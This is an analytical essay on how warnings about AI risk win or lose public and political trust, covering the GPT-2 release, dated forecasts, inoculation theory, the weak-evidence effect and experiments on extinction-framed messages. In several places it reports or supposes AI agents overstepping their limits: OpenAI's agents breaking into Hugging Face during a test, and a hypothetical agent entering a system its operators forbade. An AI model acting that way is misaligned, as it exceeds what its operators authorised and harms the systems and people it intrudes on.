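The standard example of crying wolf in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. News outlets ran headlines calling the full model too dangerous to release. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages and released the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics of later warnings have often cited the episode.

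OpenAI claimed much less about GPT-2 than the headlines suggested. It said that misuse was possible, called the delayed release an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It also argued that AI researchers would eventually need rules for publishing stronger models. But people also judge a warning by the actions that accompany it, and withholding a model suggests that its developer is confident it is dangerous. A few months without apparent misuse can therefore hurt the developer's credibility more than the warning's tentative wording would justify.

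People may also doubt the motive behind a warning. The 2023 editorial in *Nature* that prompted Price's article argued that talk of all-powerful AI helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Anyone who suspects that a company's warning is advertising will discount its next one, even if the first comes true. Independent researchers who issue similar warnings may then be distrusted too, even though they had nothing to gain. The popularity of the GPT-2 story shows that the episode gave critics a useful example, but not how many people it persuaded.

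Forecasts with dates are easier to check, though some are less clear than they look:

- In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists. This was close to a flat prediction, and Hinton should lose some trust for it. But it concerned medical scans, so it counts against his later warnings about human extinction only to the extent that both rest on the same overconfidence about the speed of progress.
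- In 2014 Elon Musk wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" lay within five years, or ten at most. He did not say what would count as seriously dangerous, so supporters and critics can both claim that the record is on their side.
- *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems overtaking human researchers in 2027. The writers later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. If the year passes without such systems, a careful reader should trust them only a little less, but many people will remember the title as a prediction.

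The last case suggests that early warners can limit the damage by putting the full range of dates in the headline, where people who never read the report will see it. A memorable date gets attention, but it also makes a probabilistic forecast sound certain.

### Trust lost through other people's failures

We can also use Bayes' rule to estimate how much trust AI safety researchers should have lost when FTX, a major donor to their field, collapsed in November 2022. Taking the money is evidence of poor judgement only if people with poor judgement were more likely to take it. FTX had also deceived professional investors, who had better means of checking its accounts. Suppose a field with poor judgement is a quarter more likely than one with good judgement to miss such a fraud. Trust in the field should then fall from 70% to about 65%. That is more than the expert who said 10% loses in a quiet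 year, but much less than an expert loses when a flat prediction fails.

Audiences may react more strongly than this, particularly if they already disliked the movement, but FTX's collapse did not stop governments from listening to safety advocates. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht names the British AI Safety Institute and the international summit at Bletchley Park as two of the most notable early successes of AI safety policy, and traces both to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates. The summit took place in November 2023, only a year after FTX failed. Advocates might have achieved even more without the scandal.

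### When experts take sides

Leicht thinks safety experts lost access to politicians for political reasons. In 2023, by his account, politicians knew they did not understand AI and were grateful to anyone who could explain it, so safety experts could add their own policy ideas to the explanation. Politicians now think they understand the subject, and many associate AI safety with Biden-era regulation. Their aides can also quickly look up which side an expert took on SB 1047. Leicht concludes that these experts can no longer present themselves as neutral, and that calling their work "AI security" will not help unless they change what they ask for.

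Trust can fall even if no warning was false. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new rule is necessary. A neutral expert would support the rule 80% of the time if it were necessary and 20% of the time if it were not, so the expert's support should raise the legislator's estimate to 63%. An expert whom the legislator sees as a campaigner might support it 90% of the time if it were necessary and 80% of the time if it were not, so that expert's support raises the estimate only to about 33%. The campaigner may know just as much about AI, but the legislator learns little from their support, having expected it either way.

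Leicht fears that advocates will make this worse by accepting easy wins. If they support a broad state bill and one of its clauses drives a few start-ups away, opponents will blame the safety movement and cite the example in the next fight. He advises advocates to save their political capital and perhaps even to distance themselves from such laws. In a comment under his essay, a reader draws a parallel with the American debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who supported a ban relied on their expertise, but equally qualified scientists disputed their claims, and the public came to see scientists as less objective.

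Leicht describes a plausible change in how politicians respond to experts, but he does not measure it, and the election of a government hostile to regulation could explain much of it. His argument is also only partly about timing, because an expert who supports any contested bill will look less neutral afterwards, no matter how long they waited or how good the bill is.

### When a warning comes true

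If false alarms reduce trust, events that confirm a warning should raise it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Researchers who had warned that AI agents would exceed what their developers had authorised could reasonably expect some credit. Suppose an earlier failure had cut an audience's trust in these researchers from 70% to 44%, and the audience considers such a break-in twice as likely if the researchers are reliable as if they are not. Its trust should then rise only to 61%.

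People who warned about extinction have a weaker claim to credit for predicting AI security failures, because many who dismiss the risk of extinction expected those failures too. To get any credit, they also need the audience to remember that they gave the warning. Some may instead credit whoever investigated the incident, or conclude that AI companies are careless without thinking any better of the people who said so earlier.

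Polls that ask whether people worry about AI cannot show whether the incidents of 2026 restored trust in the people who had warned about it earlier, because someone can become more afraid of AI and still think those people are cranks. Measuring the change would require polls that asked how much people trusted particular researchers or groups, both before and after the incidents. Without those polls, the recovery of trust remains a prediction based on the arithmetic.

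## How weak early arguments may strengthen resistance

When a warning fails, people may stop trusting whoever gave it but still listen to the same argument from someone else. Those who worry about attitude inoculation fear that an audience that has heard a weak argument will resist a better one, no matter who makes it. If they are right, one group's clumsy campaign can deprive the whole field of chances that a better spokesperson cannot win back.

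### How attitude inoculation works

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. Compton, Jackson and Dimmock (2016), in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, illustrate it with a message meant to keep teenagers from smoking:

1. The teenager already has a negative attitude to smoking.
2. The message warns that friends will challenge this attitude, so the teenager realises that it is vulnerable. Psychologists call this feeling *threat*.
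3. The message gives a weak version of what the friends might say, such as "smoking isn't really bad for you", and refutes it.
4. When the friends later make a stronger case, the teenager is motivated to resist and has some answers ready.

An inoculating message also protects people against arguments it didn't mention, an effect researchers call umbrella protection. This is the worrying part of the theory for AI safety, because someone who has heard a rebuttal of a silly argument about AI might then resist a good one.

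McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first experiment in 1961. They chose beliefs that almost everyone shared and hardly anyone had heard attacked, such as the value of brushing your teeth often. For some beliefs, students were shown counterarguments along with refutations. For others, they were shown only supporting arguments, or nothing at all. A few days later they were shown a strong attack on each belief, and they changed their minds least about the beliefs for which they had seen counterarguments refuted.

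The 1961 paper reported too few statistics to calculate the exact size of the effect. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, cautiously estimated it at about 0.9 standard deviations compared with no treatment and 0.7 compared with supporting arguments. They then repeated the experiment with 679 students at three Dutch universities, using the beliefs that antibiotics have been very important to humanity and that investing in education matters. Each student received the same kind of treatment for both beliefs, which removed a flaw in the original design. The attack came two to seven days later. The table gives average belief on a 15-point scale.

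| Treatment | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Refuted counterarguments | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

Inoculation reduced the damage from the attack by more than a third. The effect was about 0.4 standard deviations compared with no treatment, less than half the estimate for the 1961 study. Inoculated students started slightly lower, so they ended only 0.6 points above the untreated group. Inoculation clearly protected the belief about education, but for antibiotics the inoculated students did not differ significantly from untreated students. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the antibiotics essays, which were more than 60 years old, may have become less convincing.

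### How long the resistance lasts

Banas and Rains (2010) combined the results of 54 cases in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*. On average, inoculation beat no treatment by about 0.4 standard deviations and supporting messages by about 0.2. Resistance did not increase significantly with threat, which is supposed to motivate it. Inoculation therefore seems to work, but perhaps not for the reason McGuire gave. An advocate who wants to avoid inoculating people can't assume that a calm message is safer than an alarming one.

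Banas and Rains also found that resistance was about as strong after a moderate delay as immediately afterward, but weakened after about two weeks. Some effects can last much longer. Compton and colleagues describe a study in which Pfau and Van Bockern followed American schoolchildren for up to 84 weeks after showing them anti-smoking videos. The videos still had a weak effect on the children's attitudes, but none on whether they intended to avoid smoking. During those months the children also faced real pressure to smoke, which may have kept reminding them of the videos.

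These results make it hard to blame inoculation alone for damage that lasts years. If a bad argument creates resistance of 0.4 standard deviations, and this halves every six months, less than 0.01 standard deviations would remain after three years. A six-month half-life is a generous assumption, since most studies find a decline within weeks. The claim that a clumsy article published in 2023 still makes legislators resistant in 2026 would therefore need an explanation of what sustained the resistance.

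Repeated rebuttal may be one way that resistance lasts. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of propaganda techniques that reviews this research, says that inoculation wears off unless someone repeats it. *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025) tested a tool that marks propaganda techniques on web pages as people read them. People thought more critically while using the tool, but it had no detectable effect afterwards, and the paper recommends repeated exposure. A single debate on AI might therefore create little lasting resistance, but lobbyists might maintain resistance for as long as they kept rebutting the same argument every few weeks, as opponents could during the long fight over SB 1047.

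Legislators may also resist for reasons unrelated to inoculation. A senator who has voted against a bill and publicly explained why will look inconsistent if they support a similar one, even if they have forgotten every argument they heard. This resistance comes from the vote, so a bad article that never led to one would have caused far less of it.

### Would the theory apply to AI risk?

Inoculation protects an attitude that people already hold. Compton and colleagues make this a condition for designing an inoculation message, and Fransen and colleagues enforced it by excluding 188 students whose belief in either of two statements was below 10 out of 15. When the public debate began in 2023, most people had no settled view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so they had no attitude for inoculation to protect.

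But people do have related attitudes. Many believe that computers do only what their owners tell them, or that new technology generally makes life better. Few have ever had to defend these beliefs, so they resemble the ones McGuire studied. A rebuttal of a story about murderous robots might protect the belief that machines obey their owners, and the listener might then discount good evidence that some do not. There is less research on whether inoculation messages can work on people who start out neutral or opposed to the message's position. Zhou and Shen (2025), in *Persistence of Misinformation*, cite an experiment of this kind by Ivanov and colleagues. For AI, such a message would have to persuade undecided people that the risk is exaggerated and prepare them to resist later warnings.

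The second gap is that psychologists supply a refutation in their experiments, but an advocate who makes a poor case for AI risk does not rebut it. Listeners may refute it instead. Banas and Rains found that refutations people think of themselves also work, so an engineer who hears an advocate misdescribe how AI models learn could become inoculated without help. This probably requires some knowledge of the subject, since a listener who can't see what is wrong with the argument may believe it.

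Opponents can also supply the refutation. An AI company's lobbyist who quotes the weakest published argument for a bill to legislators and then refutes it has delivered a standard inoculation message. Lobbyists don't need a failed campaign to do this, because films and novels have for decades provided weak arguments that AI is dangerous. One more poor article therefore adds little. A failed bill probably adds more, because it lets lobbyists rebut something that safety advocates actually proposed.

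The lobbyist also needs to be credible. Compton and colleagues report that inoculation works better when people trust its source. *When Truth Misleads* (2026), a paper on correcting misinformation, argues that people who distrust the source may dismiss the message or even shift their views in the opposite direction. A rebuttal from an independent computer scientist could therefore inoculate many more people than one from a company that would save money if the bill failed.

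Safety advocates can use inoculation too. Before a hearing, they can warn a sympathetic legislator that companies will threaten to leave the state and explain why the threat is weak. If inoculation works in politics, it favors whoever reaches the audience first, so an advocacy group that waits two years leaves that advantage to its opponents.

### When a poor argument lowers belief by itself

A weak argument may do harm even if nobody refutes it. In 2011 the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported that weak evidence for a prediction can make people think it less likely. Brown University (2011), where they worked, said the finding had serious implications for people who persuade for a living. *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a LessWrong discussion, reproduces one of their questions, which asked how likely it was that hybrid and electric cars would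 make up at least a fifth of American cars by 2025. Some people also read that the Senate had passed a bill offering a $250 tax credit for such cars. They gave lower answers than people who had not read this, although others who saw that sentence alone rated it as evidence in favour.

New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes a similar question about whether Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010. The weak evidence was a newspaper's endorsement of one Republican candidate in Colorado. Fernbach and colleagues thought that people focus on the weak cause in front of them and forget the others. For example, a reader who learns about a $250 credit thinks about how few people it would persuade, not about fuel prices or better batteries.

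Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) offer another explanation in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*. If a prosecutor calls only one witness, who saw very little, the jury may infer that there was no better one. The researchers tested this with a game in which a contestant saw five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that were hidden from a judge. The contestant could show the judge only one stick, and earned a reward for convincing the judge that the average length was above five inches or, in other rounds, below it. A six-inch stick is weak evidence for "above", since a contestant with an eight-inch stick would presumably have shown that instead.

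The 723 people who completed the experiment first said which stick they expected a contestant to show, and then acted as the judge. About two thirds expected the strongest stick. After seeing weak evidence, this group's average belief in the contestant's claim fell to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the average for everyone else stayed at 50. Fernbach and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought one of their experiments ruled it out, so more than one process may produce the effect.

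Research on faint praise also suggests that a weak argument can count against its conclusion. If a professor writes only that a student has good handwriting, readers assume the professor had nothing better to report. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn helped develop a version of Bayes' rule that accounts for such omissions and closely fits people's judgements. Barnett and colleagues note that the inference depends on what the source knows, because nobody expects a stranger to know about the student's essays.

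The critics Elmore described feared clumsy newcomers, but a newcomer's poor argument should lower belief very little if listeners assume that experts have better ones. A poor argument from a leading researcher could do much more harm. Newcomers could also do more harm if listeners think they are presenting the field's best case. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, an EA Forum post, suggests this could happen because many people who recruit for the field are not experts in it, and their goal gives them a reason to worry less about whether their arguments are solid.

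The wider research on backfire gives less cause for concern. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that the weapons had existed. Later researchers had trouble replicating this. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 people, and none made people believe the false claim more strongly. Contradiction alone therefore does not usually strengthen people's political views.

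However, corrections are generally good evidence about a fact, while a weak argument for a law is poor evidence and is not only about facts. Wood and Porter's results therefore do not rule out the weak evidence effect or a backlash against a policy message. In an experiment with 240 adults, Hart and Nisbet (2012) found such a backlash among Republicans who read news stories about the health effects of climate change. The small sample makes this weaker evidence than Wood and Porter's, but the subject is closer to that of an AI campaign.

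### What rationalists mean by "idea inoculation"

Many people in AI safety learned about inoculation from the rationalist community around LessWrong rather than from psychology journals. In *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014), Scott Alexander defined it as becoming immune to stronger arguments against a position after hearing several weak ones. His definition doesn't mention that the weak arguments are refuted, but in his example a religious person looks into a bad argument against their faith, finds that it is false and then distrusts the next one.

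A later LessWrong post, *Idea inoculation inferential distance*, made the term popular. Inferential distance is the number of steps between what a listener already knows and what a speaker wants to explain. The post's author later deleted it, but readers' replies show how they understood it. One wrote that a quick or bad explanation of a complex idea leaves the listener with a distorted version, and that the listener then mistakes later explanations for that version and dismisses them. Another described students who meet a small part of a subject, think they have understood it and lose interest in the rest.

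This process differs from the one McGuire studied. It requires only that listeners mistakenly believe they already know what the speaker will say. They need no earlier attitude, feeling of threat or refutation. The process could therefore affect people with no opinion about AI, whose resistance is hard to explain with inoculation theory. A misunderstanding could also outlast resistance to an argument, since nothing prompts the listener to correct it. But the inoculation experiments that people cite to support "idea inoculation" tested a different effect and provide no evidence for this one.

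One commenter recommends postponing a conversation until everyone has the time and attention for it. This is sensible advice between friends, but less useful for a campaign that can't choose when the public first hears about AI risk. Another commenter points out an opposing bias, the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they encounter often. If that effect is stronger, a weak early argument could make a later one more acceptable by making the idea familiar.

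### A takeover story followed by a real incident

Suppose a listener hears a story in which AI systems become conscious, start to hate people and seize the world's weapons. A week later, the listener reads a documented report of an AI agent that broke into a computer system its operators had told it not to touch. The report describes no hatred or consciousness, and is much better evidence that AI can escape human control. Does having heard the story weaken the report's effect?

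Suppose the listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that AI agents will seriously escape human control within ten years. They think there is an 80% chance that a documented incident would already exist if the danger were real, and a 30% chance if it were not. If they had heard only about the incident, their estimate of the danger should have risen to 40%.

According to Barnett and colleagues, a listener who hears the story from a leading researcher infers that the researcher had no real incident to mention, and their belief falls from 20% to about 7%. This damage is serious, but a better argument can repair it. If the listener then learns that the incident had already happened, they realise that the researcher chose a bad example, and their belief should rise to 40%, the level it would have reached if they had never heard the story. If the incident happened only after the conversation,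 its earlier absence is still evidence, and their belief should end somewhat lower.

On the inoculation account, the story by itself changes little. The listener already believes that machines do what people tell them, and someone rebuts the story by pointing out that software cannot hate anybody. If that rebuttal blocks the same share of persuasion as the treatment did in the Dutch replication, the report raises the listener's belief from 20% to only about 33%. The table compares these predictions with those based on the rationalist account and on the loss of trust that false warnings can cause.

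| Explanation | Belief just after the story | Effect of the later report |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | Little change | Weaker, mainly among people who held an opposing attitude and met a rebuttal |
| Weak evidence effect | Falls, perhaps only if the speaker seems to be an expert | Close to normal |
| "Idea inoculation" | Little change | Weaker, because people confuse the report with the story |
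| Distrust of the speaker | May fall | Weaker only if the same speaker, or someone linked to them, presents it |

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether weak early arguments about AI risk strengthen resistance to later ones. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies inoculation theory to AI for a different purpose, proposing that people should experience AI systems' failures first hand so that they learn not to rely on them too much. Experiments that show people a single warning about AI can detect an immediate backlash, but they can't detect resistance to a second argument because they don't present one.

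A suitable experiment would first ask people whether they think machines do what their owners want. One group would later read only the report. Three other groups would hear the story first, one from a leading researcher, one from a member of the public, and one from the researcher followed by an independent expert's rebuttal. A different person would present the report to everyone, half of each group within a week and the rest after three months. The experimenters would measure belief after each stage and ask people to explain the report in their own words, to check whether they had confused it with the story.

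Fransen and colleagues calculated that they needed 326 people in each group to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. With four groups and two delays, this experiment would need about 2,600 people. A survey company could recruit that many members of the public, but no one could recruit that many legislators. Legislators also hear from lobbyists between arguments. Researchers could imitate that lobbying by sending some participants a new rebuttal every two weeks, then checking whether their resistance had lasted when the report arrived three months later.

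## What experiments show about extinction-framed messages

There may be no experiments that follow a weak argument with a strong one, but researchers have often tested how people react to a single warning about AI. Many of these tests use an *extinction-framed message*, whose main claim is that AI could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. People who argue about such messages often confuse three different results.

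Suppose a licensing law for AI developers has 50% support among people who have heard no message and 60% among people who have heard that AI threatens jobs. If support is 54% among people who have heard the extinction message, that message raised support, but by less than the jobs message did. If support is 50%, the extinction message had no effect. There is a *backlash* only if support falls below 50%.

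A campaign that gains 4 points when it could have gained 10 wastes part of its budget but still leaves the next campaign in a better position, whereas a backlash leaves it in a worse one. To detect a backlash, researchers need to compare people who saw the message with people who did not. Asking the same people before and after is less reliable, and a test that only compares messages with each other can't detect a backlash at all.

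### Messages compared with no message

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential risk (extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). Others saw headlines about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same across groups.

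The table shows how the answers of people who saw the existential headlines differed from the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. The last column gives p-values adjusted for this, and researchers usually call a result significant if the value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control | Adjusted p-value |
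|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
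| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Reading the five headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The change is modest, but a backlash would have lowered that belief. Some of the increase may come from reading anything about AI, since the control group read nothing.

The estimate of −0.42 is more worrying because, if it is real, warnings about extinction make bias and misinformation seem less serious, which would give people who campaign on those problems a good reason to resent AI safety groups. The third experiment did not reproduce the result. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true difference in that experiment probably lay between −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate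 harms. This is a fair reading, though a small distraction remains possible.

None of these ratings measures support for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants whether they supported or would sign a petition for responsible AI development, and whether they supported policies to govern AI. Comparing their answers with a control group's could reveal a backlash against regulation. But the article is about distraction, so its main text reports only the effects on beliefs about AI's risks.

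*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, offers more direct evidence on regulation. It describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans either read one of three articles or served as a control group. All three articles explained that AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One dwelt on the danger, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. Readers of every article supported a federal agency to regulate AI more than the control group did, and the differences between the three were not significant. There was no sign of a backlash on average, though the design could have detected one.

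The frightening article had the largest effect on perceived risk, raising the share of people who rated the existential risk as extremely high from 2% to 9%. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. But readers found it less credible than the hopeful one. An advocate who wants a regulatory agency would therefore have gained nothing from the more frightening tone and might have lost some trust. Johanna tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and so asks readers to be cautious about these results. A commenter also pointed out that the study used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles could explain the differences.

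An average increase in concern can also hide a backlash among a minority. If 15% of readers became half a point less concerned and everyone else became about 0.4 points more concerned, the average would still rise by about a quarter of a point. Such a backlash would matter a great deal if the minority were mostly supporters of one party, as in Hart and Nisbet's climate experiment. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology, but they do not report separate results for conservatives and liberals in their main text.

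*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, an EA Forum post, describes a study that measured concern among 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after each read one story about harm from AI. Concern rose after every story, and it rose more when the story had an identifiable victim, apparently because participants found those stories more vivid. Extinction is hard to present this way because it has no particular victim. The before-and-after design could have detected a fall in concern, although people who answer the same question twice may guess what the researchers hope to find.

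### Messages compared with each other

Many claims that extinction-framed messages fail rest on a different kind of test, in which people compare messages with one another. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages. From each set, they chose the messages that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

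The jobs theme ranked first and the children theme also did well, while existential risk had the lowest average score. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk ranked lowest in every demographic group, but the detailed results show it last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Each choice adds to one message's score and subtracts from another's, so some messages must score below average even if all 18 are persuasive. If a message about jobs would raise willingness to sign a petition by 12 points and one about extinction would raise it by 3, respondents would rank the extinction message lower. They would also rank it lower if the jobs message reduced willingness by 3 points and the extinction message reduced it by 12. The scores could therefore be identical whether both messages worked or both backfired.

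The test therefore shows that extinction has less appeal than the other themes, but not whether the extinction messages helped, did nothing or did harm. Trippenbach and colleagues go further by suggesting that a popular movement built around catastrophic risk might be "even counterproductive". They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which are involved in campaigning and policy. This work gives them experience in mobilising people, but some also have a professional interest in their recommended strategy of campaigning on everyday harms first.

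Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with older psychology, which holds that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this affects how people respond to messages about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the danger slightly higher after reading existential headlines, which wouldn't be expected if people simply shut out reminders of death. The explanation may still be right about action, because someone can accept that a danger exists and do nothing about it. *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay on the EA movement's forums, notes a similar gap in American polls, where about 22% of people thought it moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10% said they worried a lot about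 AI.

People may also be wrong about what would move them to act. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes research in which people said that a gentle, polite climate message would motivate them. When the researchers tested the messages as social media advertisements on 350,000 people, urgent and directive ones did better. This is a reason to trust signatures more than predictions of who would sign, though it doesn't show that extinction messages would do better in a similar test.

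In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered trial of how different AI harms affect people's intentions and actions. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had warned that a message that works in a survey might still fail in a campaign, and the trial included a real petition. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, reports that the Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed the petition.

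Because the trial assigned people at random, it is stronger evidence than people's own rankings, and extinction again came last. But the post gives no score for people who read about no harm, so a score of 14 could mean a small gain in willingness to act, no change or a fall. The results reported in the post show only that extinction did worse than the alternatives. Those alternatives ranked differently in the two studies. Jobs won easily in the United States but did only moderately well in Britain, where the winning theme was not included in Trippenbach and colleagues' study. An advocate who drops extinction for a more popular subject would need to test the new subject in the country where the campaign will run.

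The post supports its case with a less convincing comparison. About 300 people joined PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania gathered more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and a nearby data centre would bother people who never think about AI.

The post also says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while warnings about extinction became more common. Its source for these figures is the Seismic Foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. A fall that large could reflect a slow backlash that short experiments would miss. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for that foundation, cite the same survey as showing that concern has held steady at around 60%. The two accounts may rely on different questions. Even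 if concern did fall, the trend can't show why, because nearly everyone was exposed to the same news about AI, leaving no comparison group.

### When people hear the other side

Political warnings usually draw replies, and an informal series of polls suggests that the reply can matter more than the warning. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked roughly 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, before and after each person read one argument.

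In the first poll, counterarguments appeared under each argument. Afterwards, 21 people gave a lower probability, 7 gave a higher one and 12 gave the same one. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 80 tries. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, answers rose slightly overall. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

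The counterarguments may have persuaded people on their merits, so a fall after reading both sides is not necessarily a backlash against the argument. The practical result for a campaign is much the same, since opponents will supply the counterarguments. But only 40 people took part in the first poll, and Grace and Young did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments or not. The main poll also included a mock argument that claimed to explain how AI might threaten humanity but said only that AI might contribute a lot to music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. With answers this noisy, a shift of 1.3 points is weak evidence that the real arguments worked.

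The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates, although advocates often use it. A commenter suggested this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, while participants' own first answers averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to become less worried. A warning can therefore lower concern even among people who trust it, if they already expect something worse.

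Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found a more encouraging result for advocates after a much longer discussion. They surveyed the audience before and after a book event at Harvard, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimated probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate and six lowered it.

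The 15 people with little previous knowledge of the subject changed most. Nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to show a pattern. The survey could have detected a collective fall in concern, but only among people who had chosen to attend an evening talk about extinction. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey.

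The event had no control group, and one of the two people reporting the results was the speaker. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If their views did not change on average, the increase across everyone who took the first survey was only about 4 points. The result makes it less likely that objections always cancel out a warning, but it is weak evidence about people who would never attend such an event.

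Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* better shows what reluctant listeners think. The research group asked 1,101 Americans about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It then sorted the reasons of the 342 people who disagreed, each of whom could give more than one.

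| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of these people were objecting to the comparison with nuclear war and might still support rules for AI. Others accepted that AI was dangerous but thought the danger was far in the future, and later events could remove that objection without any new argument. Relatively few mentioned human control of AI. Hearing a story about killer robots rebutted seemed most likely to protect the belief in that control, and more people may hold this belief without thinking to mention it.

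Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, but its data can't show whether this happens, because everyone read the same statement and nobody was asked for an opinion beforehand. People's stated reasons for disagreeing may also have little to do with their actual ones. Researchers can therefore use the coded reasons to choose which messages to test, but not to detect any of the three results.

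### When a real incident supports the warning

A warning that listeners reject because the danger seems remote might work better later. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes something close to this. Engagious, an American opinion research firm, ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a script. It held the tests in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, first in late July 2026 and again in August.

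The July script moved from current problems, such as job losses, to catastrophic risks. To make those risks believable, it cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed possible.

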